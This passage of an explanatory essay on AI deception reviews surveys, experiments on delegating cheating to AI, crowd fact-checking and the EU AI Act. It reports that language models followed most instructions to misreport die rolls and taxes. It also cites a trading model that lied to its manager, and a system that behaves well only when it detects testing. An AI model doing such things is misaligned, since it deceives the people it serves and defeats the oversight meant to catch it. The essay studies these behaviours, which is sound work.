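About half of the survey respondents (50.45%) held ChatGPT's designers responsible for misleading answers, while 21.36% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. In the interviews, nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT does not deceive on purpose because it lacks consciousness. The robotics engineer said, "I take it as incompetence." These users made much the same distinction as Sarkadi between intentional and banal deception, although their opinion is not evidence of what models can do.

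Eight interviewees held the developers responsible, five the company that runs the service, and four the users, at least in part. The clinical researcher argued that the company decides what ChatGPT says and that its engineers have no control over it. A survey option such as "designers or creators" combines the two, though the difference would matter to anyone deciding whom to fine.

All but one of the interviewees wanted laws on the use of ChatGPT. The exception, a civil servant, preferred to wait because he and the people he knew used it only for entertainment. Those who wanted laws still thought that governments moved slowly and lacked expertise, and that countries would struggle to agree on common rules. Some wanted officials to write the rules with the industry. Others wanted people to get basic training before using such tools, or companies to hold back a product until enough test users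 found it accurate.

Six interviewees wanted independent third parties to verify ChatGPT's answers. A language-technology researcher objected that someone would then have to verify the verifier, in "a never-ending loop". A marketing manager feared that people would stop thinking critically once they heard that a product was vetted and regulated, so regulation could strengthen the truth-default, the tendency to assume that what we are told is true.

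Zhan and colleagues report that users accept some responsibility for checking but overwhelmingly prefer outside help to doing it all alone. This preference is in some tension with Sarkadi's proposal for mutual policing. A network of independent checkers might satisfy both, if it had funding. Zhan and colleagues suggest building help into the chat, with confidence scores, sources and prompts to check facts.

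### When people accept a machine's lie

In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) asked people about machines that deceive deliberately as part of a job, whereas the ChatGPT study covers unintended errors. They recruited 810 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 424 who finished the survey and passed attention checks.

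Each participant read five stories, about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, and spokespeople for a drug company and a government. In the marketing story, the deceiver says nothing false but exploits many people's mistaken belief that a quarter is more than a third to make a deal look better than a competitor's. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about either human or AI deceivers, and to benefit from the deception, be its target or have no part in it. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how morally permissible the deception was, how much they would trust the deceiver, how willing they would be to acquire its services and how responsible each party was.

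People judged deception by AI and by humans almost equally permissible. The ratings differed by 0.02 points, and the margin of error makes a true difference of more than about 0.4 points unlikely. Whether participants gained from the deception or were its target also made no significant difference. But they held the person who benefited about half a point less responsible when the deceiver was an AI, which suggests that people may assign the machine some of the blame they would otherwise place on whoever profits.

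Sarkadi and colleagues describe acceptance as high. The paper's text gives no average ratings, but putting the sample's average characteristics into the published regression equations gives estimates of roughly 7 out of 10 for permissibility, trust and willingness to acquire the services, and for the responsibility of the deceiver, the beneficiary and the AI's maker. More religious participants gave higher ratings on all these scales.

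The simpler explanation for high ratings of both permissibility and blame is that some participants favoured the upper part of any scale, though some may have both strongly approved and strongly blamed. If they favoured high numbers, the rating of 7 for permissibility is weak evidence of approval. The comparison between humans and machines is more reliable because this habit would affect both groups, although careless answers could also hide a real difference.

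The researchers suggest that participants saw the deceivers as doing their duty and so judged them honest in their role. They cannot test this explanation with this study, because every deceiver was doing a job and the analysis combines all five stories. They therefore also cannot tell whether people who tolerate a misleading price comparison would tolerate a misleading statement about a medicine. Sarkadi and colleagues caution that their sample does not represent the US, let alone other cultures, and that they did not cover large-scale malicious deception.

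Research on robots shows more clearly that the kind of lie matters. Brewer Gillham reports in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) that people who judged three scenarios accepted a robot's lie about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. People who excuse the first lie put kindness above honesty, as they often do with human white lies. People were also reluctant to accept lies that made a robot seem more relatable. The Queensland University of Technology reports that only 27.1% approved of one because they thought it helped the robot connect with human workers. When a cleaning robot concealed that it was filming, 80.1% also blamed the house's owner or the robot's programmer.

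### What people do when a machine can cheat for them

People's opinions about deception in a story may differ from what they do when they can profit from it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people behave when small amounts of real money are at stake. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so overstating the rolls earned more. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

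| How the rolls were reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Typed in each result | 95% |
| Program with rules | Stated what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Program with examples | Chose honest or dishonest data to train it | About 50% |
| Program with a goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The less explicitly people had to ask the AI to lie, the more of them cheated. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest, which a vague instruction reduces. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a participant who told the AI to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

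The 15% is partly a result of the researchers counting only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings as honest. But the main findings held when they compared the reported rolls instead, and also in a second experiment where participants could choose whether to delegate.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating in the die game. They asked human helpers and AI models to cheat about equally often, which agrees with Sarkadi's finding that people judge the two alike. But across the die game and a similar game about declaring income for tax, human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%.

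Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since surpassed these, so the exact rates may no longer hold. A general reminder about honesty had a limited effect on most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message, worked best, but someone would have to write such a ban for every kind of task.

Participants in Sarkadi's survey said they were no more willing to acquire a deceptive AI's services than a deceptive human's. But in an experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose a helper based on its record of past reports preferred dishonest helpers, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans.

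The die game also shows a problem with Sarkadi's intent-based definition of deception. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can deny having asked for a lie, and the simple program that produces the false report has no beliefs. A rule that required proof of intent could miss both the person and the program.

### Would people support a ban on machine deception?

None of these researchers asked whether all machine deception should be illegal. Their results suggest that people would resist a total ban, because it would cover the comforting lies they accept from robots as well as concealed cameras. A rule that only banned machines from misrepresenting what they are or can do would probably be more popular, since people reject those lies most clearly.

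Support for a rule would not guarantee that people kept it. Köbis and colleagues found that after doing a task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it. The researchers therefore propose that people should always have the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default. That would remove some of the temptation to cheat without requiring anyone to decide which lies are acceptable.

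## His proposals set against real institutions and laws

Sarkadi's remedies depend on letting the people and machines that use shared information check where it comes from. Drawing on the strategy that won in their simulations, Sarkadi and colleagues advise in their 2021 paper that members of a community investigate sources case by case and demote those that mislead. They also recommend making each source's past statements public, so that anyone can compare them with what turned out to be true. The paper leaves open who would do this work. The researchers think the news media, the obvious candidate, has largely failed in that duty.

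### Silk Road and WikiTribune

Their main example of success is Silk Road, an online drug market that the FBI closed in 2013. Buyers could not sue a dishonest dealer, so they used the site's forum to compare what vendors had promised with what arrived. Much like the interrogators in the model, members earned rewards for exposing bad vendors. Sarkadi and colleagues credit this system, with some regret, for making Silk Road the best place to deal drugs.

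Silk Road is a weaker example than it looks, because someone who orders a drug finds out whether the parcel came, while the reader of a false news story may never learn that it was false. The site was also less decentralised than the researchers suggest. Its founder, Ross Ulbricht, took a commission on sales and held buyers' payments until the goods arrived, so vendors answered to a central authority as well as to reviewers. Vendor reviews did not protect customers of Evolution, a later market of the same kind, from its administrators, who vanished in 2015 with the money they were holding.

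The second example, WikiTribune, had a better purpose than the first but a worse record. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales started it as a crowdfunded news site, where a few paid journalists worked with volunteers to find stories and check facts. It never attracted a lively community, which Wales blamed on the site's design. In 2019 he turned it into WT.Social, a social network that was funded by donations, had no advertising and encouraged members to take down bad content themselves.

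WT.Social did not become a serious rival to the large networks, and Wales started again. According to The Media Leader's *Wikipedia co-founder announces Twitter rival ‘pilot’*, he was testing Trust Café, which he called a "small pilot project". It replaces likes and shares with votes by trusted members on how trustworthy others are. In Sarkadi's simulations, a successful strategy can spread to everyone because they all belong to one population, but in practice most users of misleading platforms never visit the careful alternative.

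### Crowd checking at scale

Community Notes, on the social network X, has the audience that Wales's projects lacked. Volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's drafts. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which makes it harder for one political side to outvote the other.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes, and estimated how the posts with published notes would have spread without them. Notes reduced reposts by 46% and likes by 44% after they appeared, but only by about 12% and 13% over the whole life of a post, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

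The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of about 1.7 million notes had stayed unpublished. Those published in 2025 took an average of 14 days to appear.

Accuracy is the system's strength. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) examined 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. There is plenty of published evidence on vaccines, so notes on breaking news may be less accurate. The requirement for agreement probably improves accuracy, but it also causes much of the delay. Sarkadi's simulations leave out this trade-off, because their interrogators investigate after every game and never disagree.

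Community Notes is also only partly decentralised. Volunteers check the posts, but X wrote the rule for publishing notes and can change it or close the programme.

### When suspicion misleads

Investigators can harm honest people too. Judging deception from surface cues such as facial expressions works little better than chance, and being suspected can itself produce cues that seem to confirm the suspicion. Sarkadi and colleagues give the example of Shakespeare's Othello, who suspects his wife, Desdemona, of adultery. She weeps because she sees that nothing she says will change his mind. He mistakes her distress for guilt and kills her. Psychologists call this mistake the Othello error.

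The sceptical software agents in Sarkadi's 2019 work make a similar mistake. An unskilled deceiver expects a lie to fail, so it tells the truth instead. The listener assumes the message is a lie and forms a false belief that nobody meant to cause.

In a society of investigators, this could make most accusations false. Suppose one message in 20 is deceptive and investigators judge both honest and deceptive messages correctly 55% of the time. Out of 2,000 messages, they would catch 55 of the 100 deceptive ones but also wrongly flag 855 honest ones, so about 94% of their accusations would be false. Even if they were right 90% of the time, about two-thirds of their accusations would be false.

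The Othello error threatens Sarkadi's system if members judge one another by how honest they seem. The danger is smaller if they compare claims with evidence that others can inspect, which is closer to what he recommends. But deceivers can also make accusations. Sarkadi and colleagues note that calling true news fake is a form of deception, though they leave this out of their model.

*Self-governing systems* (2025), a paper on communities of people and software that make their own rules, lists safeguards including records that nobody can later deny, discipline that members can appeal against, and trustworthy gatekeepers. It also warns of the "iron law of oligarchy", the tendency of even democratic organisations to fall under the control of a few. An appeal needs someone with the authority to overturn a decision. Randomly chosen juries could hold that authority without a permanent central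 body, but the community would still need a procedure that everyone accepts as final.

### Machines that investigate and explain

Sarkadi and colleagues hope for AI editors and journalists that would do some of the checking. These would have to reason about arguments, discuss them with members, and explain their decisions so that the community could hold them accountable. X took a step in this direction in July 2025, when it began to let AI programs draft Community Notes, though human raters still decide which drafts appear. The AI programs could reduce the shortage of writers, but they do not make raters agree any faster.

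Tarsney proposes a more cautious version, in which defensive systems add context to AI-generated statements. He argues that these systems can provide some protection against more powerful agents without being agents themselves, that is, without pursuing goals of their own. Sarkadi's investigators would have to understand deception well enough to recognise it, and he and his colleagues accept that machines with this ability might use it to deceive. A simpler system that adds context would probably miss more deception, but it would be less likely to deceive people itself.

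Sarkadi proposes DAMAS, a software framework to help human investigators explain suspected deception. AI researchers would build two kinds of simulation. The first would model a few agents in detail, including what each believes about the others. The second would model how deception spreads through a population. Analysts would then use the simulations to compare explanations of a real case.

The comparison borrows from the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence analysts use to weigh evidence against several explanations at once. Sarkadi says the method is tedious and mentally demanding to do by hand. DAMAS would present each explanation as a story, break it into smaller stories, and use arguments to link each of those to the evidence. Analysts could ask what would have happened if some detail had been different, and then choose the story that best explains the facts.

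Suppose a shop's chatbot tells customers that an item is nearly sold out when the warehouse is full. The bot may have learned that false urgency increases sales, a manager may have told it to make the claim, or it may have read an old stock list. If the bot kept making the claim after the shop corrected the list, the old list would be a less likely explanation. The bot's instructions might then help to decide between the other two. This reasoning is a good defence against the Othello error because it forces the investigator to consider innocent explanations.

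Sarkadi promises too much when he writes that DAMAS could "ensure bias-free intelligence analysis". Its conclusions would depend on the theories built into the simulations, and he concedes that poor theories would mislead analysts. He also wants AI storytellers to guide analysts through a case by modelling how they think, which is the same skill a deceiver needs. An analyst may then accept a story because it is told well rather than because the evidence supports it. The paper describes what the framework would do "if developed" and reports no trial of it. An outside investigator would also need the chatbot's instructions and records, which a company has little reason to hand over unless the law requires it.

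### The case for stricter law

Park and colleagues define deception without requiring intent, and they want regulation to apply before the public encounters a deceptive system. They propose that regulators treat AI systems capable of deception as high-risk by default, or ban them as an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to test for deception, keep logs, report incidents and withhold a system until reliable tests showed it was trustworthy. The best argument for this is that developers can run thousands of tests and inspect the model, while users see only a convincing answer.

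The weakness is that "capable of deception" could describe nearly every capable chatbot, since experiments have induced many ordinary language models to deceive. The category would then not help regulators decide which to examine first. Tests can also backfire. Park and colleagues acknowledge that training a system to pass consistency checks might teach it to lie more consistently.

They also propose "bot-or-not" laws that would require chatbots to introduce themselves as AI and generated images to carry a clear sign, such as a thick red border. Since cheats can remove a border, companies could add hidden watermarks or keep a searchable database of what their systems produce. People could use digital signatures to prove that a picture or text came from them.

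Tarsney would go further and hold AI-generated content to stricter standards than human speech, with "extreme transparency" requirements, because one model can mislead far more people than one human liar can. Participants in Sarkadi's 2023 survey judged deception by humans and by AI almost equally permissible, but they rated single episodes, so the survey doesn't show what people think of the same deception repeated a million times. Stricter standards for AI would be hard to enforce, however, because people can publish misleading AI-generated text under their own names.

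### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act includes parts of this approach. Article 5 bans certain deceptive techniques. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, which influence people without their awareness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers later added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to systems with unintended harmful effects.

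The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

- someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- these techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently
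- the result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be

The ban can apply even if a system learned to deceive without any human wanting it to. This avoids the difficulty of proving intent in court, which Sarkadi's definition would create. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when it is being tested, behaves well, and resumes its bad behaviour afterwards. The ban mostly doesn't cover ordinary chatbot errors if the company has warned users and added safeguards, and the system is neither meant for nor used in sensitive areas such as health or elections.

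The other conditions make the ban narrow. In the case of the trading model that lied to its manager about inside information, a regulator would have to show that the lie changed a decision and was likely to cause significant harm. The ban is even harder to apply to the slow pollution of shared knowledge, because each falsehood may do little damage and affect no identifiable decision. Because offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

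The Act's transparency duties are much broader. Under the text in force, given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, though satire and art need only a discreet notice. AI-written text that informs the public also needs a label, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

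The timetable changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In December 2026 the position is as follows.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful deceptive techniques | 2 February 2025 |
| Disclosure of chatbots, deepfakes and some public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, newer systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
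| High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The bot-or-not part of Park and colleagues' proposals is therefore law in Europe, but the high-risk part is still to come. It will classify systems by what people use them for, and the ability to deceive will not by itself make a system high-risk.

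A label corrects a false belief about who or what made a message, but the message may still be false. The ChatGPT users whom Sarkadi and his co-authors surveyed knew they were talking to a machine, and many still took its answers on trust. The exception for text reviewed by a human also depends on how carefully that person reads it.

Disclosure does address a real problem, since many people who use AI to persuade others do not say so. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 videos from the US midterm elections that were made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Some used AI only to replace stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that never took place. The 70% figure does not show how many of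 the videos misled anyone, or how many broke a law, since rules differ between states.

### Where law and checking compete, and where they need each other

The two approaches conflict most directly over who decides what is false. Sarkadi and colleagues' best argument against central regulation is political and draws on the idea of the public sphere, in which citizens keep control of the state by forming opinions through open discussion. A government that rules on truth can protect its own falsehoods. The AI Act gives some support to this worry, because its duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot does not cover most systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Citizens and journalists have to watch for abuses of that exception themselves.

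Most of the Act's transparency rules, however, give people information to check claims with and do not require an official to decide what is true. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that AI agents must reveal that they are artificial and whom they act for. This would help a reputation system a great deal, because members could attach a bot's bad record to its owner, who cannot return under a new name as easily as the bot can.

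Regulators can also use legal powers to obtain evidence that volunteers cannot. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order companies to keep records, give access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent experts to help. An investigator using something like DAMAS would need this evidence. Public money could also pay for checking, much as a tax on cooperators rewards the interrogators in Sarkadi's simulations, whereas Wales's social network had to rely on donations.

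Regulators in turn depend on outsiders to notice problems. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to the national authority, and independent researchers counted the undisclosed election videos. But while volunteers can correct a public post on X, they usually can't see what a chatbot tells one person. For private conversations, testing before release and access to company records matter more than volunteers, however many there are.
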